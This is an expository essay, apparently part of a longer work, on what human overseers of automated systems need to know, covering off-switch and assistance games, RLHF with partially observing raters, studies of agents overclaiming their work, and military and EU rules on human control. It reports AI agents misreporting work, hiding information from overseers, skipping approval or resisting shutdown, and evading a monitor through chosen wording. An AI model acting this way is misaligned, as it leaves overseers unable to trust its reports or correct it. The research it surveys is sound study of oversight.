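Language models can compose a new display for each moment. The shore operator could ask what is happening and read that one fishing boat lies ahead and will pass clear on the left. This sentence is easier to take in than a chart, but it omits the boat's distance and the source and age of its position. If the position is four minutes old, a boat travelling at 10 knots could now be more than a kilometre from where he thinks it is. Fluent text gives no visual sign that the position is old, as a fading symbol or a growing circle would.

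Hildebrandt (2026), in *Governing the Transition to Action*, argues that software can support an operator's situation awareness only if it maintains an up-to-date model of the situation. Hildebrandt calls this "artificial situation awareness". The term stands for ten engineering requirements and does not imply consciousness. The requirements include live data, predictions, a record of past events, a trail from each conclusion back to its source, explicit rules for when to alert or advise, and continuous checks on the software's own reliability.

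Hildebrandt judges that a language model alone fails most of these tests because it has no connection to current events and no lasting memory of them. Letting it search a collection of documents helps somewhat, but these searches return passages that resemble the question, and the most important fact may not resemble it. A search for the fishing boat might find the rules on fishing vessels and miss a notice that half the radar is switched off for repairs.

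The proposed remedy separates the record of the situation from the language models that use it. In Hildebrandt's design for a simulated air traffic control centre, several programs share two databases. One holds the rules, such as how far apart aircraft must stay, and only experts can change it. The other holds current traffic and records when each change was made and by which program. Ordinary code can calculate the distances between aircraft. A supervising program checks for old data and contradictions, such as one program predicting a conflict in four minutes while another predicts that the planes will separate by themselves. The system then informs the controller, makes a recommendation, or asks the controller to confirm an action, depending on the urgency and its own confidence. It cannot send commands to operational systems itself.

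Hildebrandt's paper compares what each design could do in principle and does not test the architecture on controllers. Some of the objections to a language model working alone also would not apply to one that can query the radar directly. There is still a good case for a separate record, because testers could compare a generated summary with it and count the false statements. They could then use the list of information needs to count what the summary left out.

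The shared record is still a situational representation and can be wrong. A time stamp shows when a program wrote an entry, which may be long after anyone last looked at the thing it describes. Copying the outdated label on the Minab school into a new database would have given it a new date. Each entry therefore also needs the date of the observation it is based on. Hildebrandt also warns that programs built on the same language model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement may add little confidence that they are right.

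One of the ten requirements could create a new gap in the operator's knowledge. Hildebrandt wants the software to estimate how busy a controller is and adjust the number and prominence of alerts accordingly. The aviators' results suggest that a busy person may well benefit from seeing less. But when no new alerts appear, the shore operator needs to know whether the sea is empty or the software is withholding alerts because he seems too busy. A small on-screen count of withheld alerts would let him tell the difference, and any alert about a boat inside the 2.5 km limit should appear however busy he is.

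## What changes when the machine knows more than the person overseeing it?

A machine often has information that never reaches its operator's screen. A truck's cameras may detect a sagging container that isn't on the port's map, and a coding agent may read a hundred files while its supervisor opens none. Researchers have used small mathematical games to work out who should make the decision when a person and a machine know different things.

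### Why a machine might wait for approval

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot is built to do what is best for the human but, unlike the human, is uncertain what that is.

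Suppose the port operator can see into the lane and the truck cannot. With the same gains and losses as before, entering at once averages −11 points and switching off gives 0. Waiting averages 9 because the operator stops the truck only when someone is there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse for a robot than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever it is uncertain whether the action would turn out good or bad.

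The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. If the port operator judged the lane correctly only 60% of the time, the truck would do better to switch itself off than to ask her, just as she did better to ignore a light of that accuracy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and found that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to another condition, which the original researchers had also noted. The robot has a reason to wait because the human knows something it can't otherwise learn. If it can get the same information elsewhere, it may do better to disable the switch, find out, and then decide.

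### The file-deletion game

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. Both the human and the robot have partial observability, meaning that each sees only part of the relevant state of the world.

In the main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the payoff to both of them if the code runs. Otherwise, the payoff is 0.

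| | Legacy code, for 1.0 | Modern code, for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Her computer runs 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, she has to decide without knowing the code type. Running the code on version 1.0 would average (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. Running it on version 2.0 would average (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Across the four equally likely cases, the pair averages (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

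They can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on 2.0. The only difference is that legacy code now runs on version 1.0. She would have refused it there because she couldn't tell it from the code that crashes her computer. The average rises to (3 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best the pair can do with what each of them knows.

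| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| The assistant decides everything alone | 1/2 |
| The assistant always waits | 1 |
| The assistant runs legacy code unasked and waits with modern code | 7/4 |
| The assistant always waits, and she can also see the code type | 2 |

The third arrangement improves the results but takes the decision away from her in half of the cases. One of those cases is legacy code on version 2.0, which she would have refused if she had known what it was. In the last row she makes every decision and the result is also the best, so she loses nothing by keeping control if she has the missing fact.

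The assistant could supply that fact in one word, "legacy" or "modern". Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, there is always a best arrangement in which it waits every time. But if the assistant misstates the code type in a share *e* of cases, and she believes it, the average falls to 2 − 3.5*e*. Once *e* exceeds 1 in 14 (about 7%), the pair would do better if the assistant went back to running legacy code without asking.

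### Telling the human more can mean asking her less

Two of the general results are reassuring. If one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, that party can make every decision with no loss to either. Giving either party more information also never lowers the best payoff they can reach together.

A better-informed human does not necessarily get to decide more often. One variant of the game has three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code.

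| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best to always wait for her approval. She refuses on versions 1.0 and 1.1 and approves on version 2.0, for an average of 1 point. If she sees the whole number, she refuses only on version 1.0, and the average rises to 7/6 if the assistant keeps waiting. But the pair can now average 4/3 if the assistant runs code A without asking. That would have been a mistake before, because her refusals prevented a loss of 2 points on version 1.1. Now she approves on version 1.1, so asking her about code A only prevents a gain of 1 point on version 1.0.

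Giving the assistant less information, or letting it send one more kind of message, can also make it ask less often. If its developers have trained it only to maximise the joint payoff, a designer therefore can't assume that adding a sensor to the operator's screen will make the assistant consult the operator more.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), the finding shows that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. In the model, disabling an off switch is the same move as running code without asking, although resisting shutdown sounds more alarming than the file-deletion example.

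The model assumes that the person and the assistant want the same thing, that the person is rational, that asking is free and that the game lasts one step. The main finding is that even under these ideal conditions, the assistant may do best not to ask. The assumption of shared goals matters most for anyone who would use this result to justify letting a machine skip approval. If one of the files is the person's only copy of a photograph and the payoff table leaves this out, an assistant that runs legacy code without asking removes her last chance to object. Garber and colleagues warn that a payoff function may not capture everything a person wants.

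Giving the human more information can lower the payoff if she irrationally ignores what a request for approval implies about the assistant's information. Even when she knows everything, the loss from interrupting her can outweigh the benefit of asking. At the port, waiting is worth 9 points per truck, so if each interruption reduced the payoff by more than 9 points, the truck would do better to switch itself off.

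### A request that nobody reads as a warning

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, makes asking costly and lets the human and the machine meet repeatedly. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a top shelf. Its sensors have found that a bracket is partly collapsed, which the operator can't see from the floor. The grab is worth 430 points on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. She puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so she expects

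0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 points

and would let the robot go ahead. If she treats its request for approval as routine, she will approve that too. Asking costs 100 points and would change nothing, so even a robot that shares her goals does best not to ask, and the stack will probably fall.

If the operator and the robot both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would know from the request to stop it. Spending 100 points would then save 840. Tong calculates that this failure occurs whenever the operator puts the chance of a hazard at or below about 34%. Above that, she would stop the robot anyway.

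She can also learn from results. With a broken bracket, the robot drops an item or topples the stack 90% of the time, and with a sound one it never does. One accident would therefore correct her belief, but only after she had let it happen. Tong recommends making requests credible, or rare enough to be informative. If a port's trucks ask for approval at every lane, a request gives no warning. A message naming the broken bracket would be better, but the robot in this model can only ask or not ask.

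### When a helpful machine hides something

A machine acting in the operator's interests might also serve her better by showing her less. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, say that an assistant interferes with a person's observations if it leaves her with less information, in Blackwell's sense, than she would have had under another action with the same effect on the world.

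In one example, a person has to choose a software version to install from a list. The assistant knows which versions are compatible with her other software. It can't talk to her, but it can remove items from the list, so it should remove the incompatible versions. Each removal hides the fact that a version is available, but if she knows the assistant's rule, she can infer that the versions left are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always a best arrangement without interference, if interference is judged by the whole rule rather than by each removal. If the assistant could tell her what it knows, it wouldn't need to remove anything.

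That proof assumes that the person also plays perfectly. In another example, she chooses between two settings, one worth nothing and the other worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page would tell her which is better and by how much, while a short summary would tell her only which is better. In the model, she makes more mistakes when she expects the difference to be small. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 points, chooses it 98% of the time and averages 3.93 points. With the manual, she chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point, and averages 3.86 points overall. The summary's advantage is so small that the example is better evidence that withholding information can help than that it usually does.

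An assistant might even mislead the person overseeing it to learn her preferences. If it needs to know what kind of computer she prefers, but the two on offer are of the same kind, it could make one look different and see which she picks. This could benefit her later, but she would be choosing based on false information.

The researchers also simulated a choice among five products, in which the human and the assistant had information about different qualities and the assistant could hide products from the human. When the assistant had no information that the human lacked, hiding products only made the results worse. The more such information it had, the more products were worth hiding, but only up to a point, because hiding a product also meant losing the benefit of what only the human knew about it.

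An operator can't easily tell whether a machine has hidden something to help her or for another reason. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let people override the interference.

### Training on what the rater can see

These games start with a machine that has the same goals as the person. Developers try to produce such machines partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare examples of a model's work and pick the better one, software learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model to score well on those predictions. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what happens if the raters see only part of what the model did.

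The "return" of a piece of work is its total true value. A rater who sees only part of the work has to form a belief about the rest, so she judges it by the return she expects given what she saw. Overestimation is the amount by which this apparent return exceeds the true one, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. On average, therefore,

apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

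Suppose training settles on a way of working that raters score highest, while the best way of working gets a lower score. The trained model then has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best way would, which raises the left-hand side of the equation. Either overestimation has risen, underestimation has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call a rise in overestimation "deceptive inflation", because the model looks better than it is. They call a fall in underestimation "overjustification", because the model gives up real value to make a good impression.

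In this invented example, an agent can do the same job in three ways.

| Way of working | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Does the job well and reports briefly | 10 | 8 |
| Does the job badly and leaves the faults out of its report | 4 | 9 |
| Does the job fairly well and spends the remaining time documenting it | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Training would favour the second row, deceptive inflation. If the raters became more suspicious of reports that mention no faults and marked them down to 7, training would instead favour the third row, overjustification. Scepticism alone doesn't solve the problem, because the raters still can't tell whether the work behind a short report is good or bad.

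The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, a simple model of how people choose, and that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes that the rater doesn't know how the AI tends to behave. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how often the AI hid its faults would give ratings that were right on average. The theorem doesn't require the AI to intend to deceive anyone.

Developers could try to correct for what raters can't see. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training that accounted for the rater's limited view found it in three, once by luck. It failed where two outcomes with different values looked identical to the rater, because no number of ratings can distinguish them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) suggests a simpler precaution for some cases, which is to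 show the software that learns from the ratings only what the rater saw, so that it doesn't treat her ratings as judgements about things she never observed. *RLHS* (2025) proposes asking people to rate an interaction after they have experienced its results, when they have less to guess and are harder to influence.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested the problem on small language models. In one task, the models answered questions and could access a forbidden source of answers. They used it in less than 1% of cases at first, but in nearly all cases after training that rewarded only success. The researchers then added a monitor, a second model that read the full record and accused the model being trained of specific violations. A third model checked each accusation against the record, and the model being trained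 lost reward for confirmed violations. Use of the forbidden source fell to almost zero.

When the monitor stopped learning, agents sometimes found wording that got past it even though it had access to the record, and training then reinforced that wording. A monitor smaller than the agent did about as well as one of equal size, as long as it kept learning.

### When the report is all the overseer has

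People who supervise AI agents often see little besides the agent's own account of its work. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and compared their final reports with the record of which files the models had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. The report was misleading in 80.4% of those runs, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files.

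A claim of completeness was very weak evidence. Agents made it falsely in 409 runs, and only 366 runs were complete, so at most 47% of such claims could have been true. Agents that made the claim falsely also missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The test was lenient, because it counted a file as read if the agent had seen a single line that appeared nowhere else.

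Coding agents' reports on real work are also unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. Of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated the success of the task. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to sort out such a problem.

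An agent that misreports its own actions leaves a gap in the supervisor's understanding of the system, while one that misreports its surroundings leaves a gap in her situation awareness. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of failures, found misreported actions in 10.3% of the accounts and misreported surroundings in 3.2%. Misreported actions may appear more often only because users catch them more easily.

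True sentences can also mislead. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments and submitted the best result, mentioning the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once evaluators removed the effect of this selection.

### What independent information adds

Suppose everything the port operator knows about a lane comes from the truck. The theorem about the better-informed party implies that a truck that shares her goals and already knows her priorities gains nothing by waiting for her decision. If its goals differ from hers, she can't tell from what she knows about the lane. Her approval is useful only if she has information from another source, such as a camera that the truck doesn't control or a call to the maintenance office.

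Yang and colleagues describe a user whose program could not find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and saw the same errors. When challenged, the agent found that its new routine was discarding every instruction it was supposed to carry out. Restarting the server took no expertise, but it let the user check the fix directly without relying on the agent's report.

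Automated checks can take over some of this work. Yang and colleagues built a program, based on a language model, that compares each claim with the record of the agent's work. On 419 reports it scored about 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising sound and unsound reports, 13 points more than the same model scored when simply asked to find false claims. But such a program can't check facts that the record leaves out. The researchers couldn't classify 56 (14%) of the 395 disputed claims they collected, because the records didn't establish the relevant facts. Likewise, a record of a truck's sensor readings can't reveal a mechanic whom the sensors missed.

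Even occasional checks can change what training rewards. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing easily obtained ratings of partial evidence with some ratings of the full facts, which take more effort. In the invented example, suppose raters investigate a random share *p* of jobs thoroughly enough to learn the true return. Good work with a brief report then averages 8 + 2*p*, and bad work with the faults left out averages 9 − 5*p*. Good work scores higher than concealment once *p* exceeds 1 in 7, and higher than excessive documentation, which stays at 8.5, once *p* exceeds 1 in 4. This works only if the agent cannot predict which jobs the raters will investigate or alter the evidence they will use.

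## What do laws and official policies require the human to know?

In war, checking a report against independent information is a legal duty. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, treats the duty as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Most other official rules on human control mainly cover knowledge of the machine, and few set a measurable standard.

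### The duty to verify a target

The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them at the time. Lawyers often trace this test to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him. He was wrong, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because he could honestly have reached that conclusion from what he knew. Article 57 makes the test stricter by also requiring attackers to try to learn the facts, so they can't plead ignorance of something they could feasibly have checked.

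What is feasible depends on time, resources and conditions. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes to identify a moving aircraft, while the planners of the Minab strike were targeting a fixed building in a place the United States could observe freely. Unclassified satellite images showed the building's civilian use. American doctrine also requires targeting officers to use current data from all available sources instead of accepting a label inherited from a database. Just Security therefore finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do "everything feasible". Failing to check would itself breach Article 57, separately from the breach involved in hitting a school.

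The planners' best defence, that they had only days to review more than 1,000 candidate targets, looks weak. If a reviewer needed half an hour to compare each site with a recent image and search for it online, the whole list would take about 500 hours, or one working week for 13 people. The American military could easily provide that many reviewers.

Deciding whose information counts is harder. The analyst's 2019 remarks about the site never reached a commander. If the test covers only what the approving commander could see, the commander may have acted reasonably, because everything in the file agreed. If it covers what the military as a whole knew or could easily look up, the correct information was available. Just Security leans towards the second reading, noting that a military lawyer who reviewed the target using the same stale label would not have found the error, and calls the failure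 systemic. The second reading also creates better incentives, since under the first a commander is legally safer with a badly connected database.

The protocol also requires attackers to presume that a school is civilian when they are in doubt. Because the presumption applies only when there is doubt, it would not have helped in Minab if nobody doubted the label.

The duty of care continues after the first missile. Just Security reports that three missiles hit the compound, and that the second hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the surviving pupils. If the military had programmed all three in advance and nobody had reassessed the site between strikes, that would raise a separate legal concern.

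Criminal law depends more on what people actually knew. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must prove that an attacker intended to hit a civilian object. Someone who believed the label did not intend that, however careless they were. According to Just Security, an American military charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic because it covers negligence. This reasoning assumes that nobody in the chain knew about the school. If the UN fact-finding mission was right that the United States knew of a substantial risk, the assumption fails.

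### Who has to know?

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which can be many people. In a paper for a UN expert meeting in 2016, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants presupposes situation awareness. The law forbids attacks on civilians and surrendering soldiers, but it doesn't supply the ability to recognise them. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding his sheep or a soldier about to surrender. Telling which he is depends on circumstances that nobody can list in advance, so Suchman concluded that nobody could program a weapon to make the distinction lawfully.

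The part of her argument about programming has weakened since 2016, because current AI systems learn from examples and don't need a complete list. The rest doesn't depend on the technology, because whoever or whatever makes the distinction needs to know the circumstances, and a better classifier can't supply facts its sensors never picked up.

In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof draws on existing air force practice to argue that human control is distributed over the whole targeting process. An F-16 pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without ever seeing the target, but by then analysts have identified the building, lawyers have reviewed it and a commander has approved the strike. Anyone who looked only at the pilot would conclude that an ordinary airstrike lacks human control.

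Several governments took a similar view in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of one session, Israel's delegate said that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate it, without supervising it continuously. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds, too quickly for a human to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, agreed that the law doesn't always require people to control the weapon directly, but said they must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

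Ekelhof's account, in which control is distributed along a chain of people, describes military practice well, but the Minab strike also went through such a chain. Control can be distributed only if someone in the chain knows the decisive fact and that fact is still true when the weapon strikes.

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives an example of how a commander's knowledge can become outdated between launch and impact. An army uses a civilian bus to carry soldiers, which makes it a lawful target, and then returns it to civilian use before an autonomous weapon finds it. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because these rarely become civilian. Under that limit, a commander could rely on older information but would still need to check it, since buildings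 on a naval base can change their use too.

### The UN text of September 2026

These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its group of governmental experts adopted a report, dated 4 September 2026, that requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems complies with the law applicable in armed conflict. The report also requires that people can understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) discusses the report, and the group's chair summarised the result for delegates preparing the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

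The wording is weaker than in earlier drafts, such as the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, which had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Israel welcomed the new word order because the old one could suggest that a human must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the last day that it understood the phrase to create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law.

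The requirement about understanding also changed. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, the chair told delegates that understanding "is difficult to ensure", so the text would ensure only that the system "can be understood". An army could arguably meet this requirement by providing a good manual, even if the commander never read it. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version also dropped all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes.

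According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the draft that states debated that week listed practical measures, including limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon. Such limits reduce how much a commander has to know, because it is easier to be sure who will be in one square kilometre for ten minutes than in a province for a week. But the ICRC told delegates that the measures set no thresholds, such as a maximum area or time, and Bangladesh complained that phrases like "can limit" risked making safeguards optional.

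The text would not have covered the strike on Minab either. It concerns weapons that select targets themselves, and the chair recorded that a group of targets the attackers have picked is a different case. Under this definition, a missile sent to coordinates that planners chose from a database is an ordinary weapon, no matter how little the planners knew about the building.

The report is not binding. In November 2026, the review conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They are to recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately, according to Anews. The month before, 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, but the convention works by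 consensus, so a few opponents can block what most members want. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control.

### The Pentagon's directive

The United States opposes "human control" as a legal requirement. In March 2026 its delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that the United States again sought flexibility on human judgement in September.

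The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American officials have defended the word as flexible enough to suit different weapons and circumstances.

The directive requires that trained operators be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and activate and deactivate its functions. It addresses knowledge of the surroundings less directly, by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or seek further input from the operator. Choosing a sensible area requires knowing who is in it, but the directive doesn't state how recent or complete that knowledge must be.

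### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, contains the best-known civilian rule on human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Companies must design these systems so that human overseers can understand their capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, resist the tendency to trust the systems too much, and override or stop them. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most of the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

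Nearly everything on that list concerns understanding of the system. The port operator might satisfy every item and still not know about the mechanic. A court could interpret the duty to notice malfunctions more broadly, since a truck driving towards a kneeling man looks abnormal only to someone who knows he is there. But Article 14 doesn't expressly require an overseer to have any information about the surroundings beyond what the system provides.

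The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring operators to understand a system's environment in its rule for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This helps most if each of them looks for new evidence.

### Testing awareness before approval

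Nuclear regulators go further and review evidence of what operators understand. After the Three Mile Island accident, American rules began to require control rooms that reflect current knowledge of human factors. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff assess new designs with a guide called the *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, last revised in 2012. The applicant has to put crews through realistic scenarios, including accidents and failed instruments, in a simulator of the complete control room. The tests measure the crews' situation awareness and workload, as well as the safety of the simulated plant.

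The guide sets no minimum score for awareness. Applicants choose the measures and must set the criteria before the test, so they can't loosen them after seeing the results. If crews fail a measure the applicant has designated as pass/fail, the applicant must resolve the problem before the reviewers accept the design. But an applicant may choose to use awareness scores only to diagnose problems, in which case a poor score need not block approval.

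Nuclear designers have an advantage that armies lack. A simulator can reproduce one plant very closely, but nobody can rehearse a war that precisely.

### Should the rules name a number?

| Rule | What the person has to know about the situation | Measurable standard for that knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | That the target is not civilian, as far as it is feasible to verify | None |
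| UN expert text, September 2026 | What effects to expect in the circumstances | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Enough for "appropriate" judgement | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Nothing expressly beyond the system and its output | None |
| US nuclear review guide | What is happening in the plant | The applicant sets one before testing |

European air traffic standards set numerical requirements for the surveillance data on a controller's screen, but not for what the controller understands.

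A numerical requirement is easier to audit than a requirement that a commander's information be "adequate", because an auditor can simply check the date on a photograph. For example, a rule could require an image less than 30 days old for every fixed target, plus one source independent of the target database. The seven-year-old imagery of Minab would have failed that test, though someone would still have had to look at the new image with an open mind.

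A required level of accuracy is harder to defend. Like the port's warning light, a target list needs to be more accurate for some uses than for others, so one figure can't suit them all. A fixed figure can also permit mistakes. If the rule required 99% accuracy, a commander with a list of 1,000 targets could strike ten wrong buildings and still comply. The "feasible" standard is stricter for an army with many satellites than for one with none, but a single figure would be too easy for the first or impossible for the second.

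Proving accuracy also takes a lot of checking. To be 95% confident that fewer than ten of those 1,000 entries are wrong, inspectors would have to check about 260 at random and find no errors. They could do that for buildings, but accuracy is much harder to prove for operators. If ten crews took a simulator test and all passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

The better case is for setting numerical limits in advance for each particular use, as nuclear applicants do. For a strike on a fixed site, these could be the maximum age of the last observation and the minimum number of independent sources. Meeting both limits wouldn't guarantee that the commander understands what is there, but a reviewer could check them before the launch without knowing what is actually in the building.
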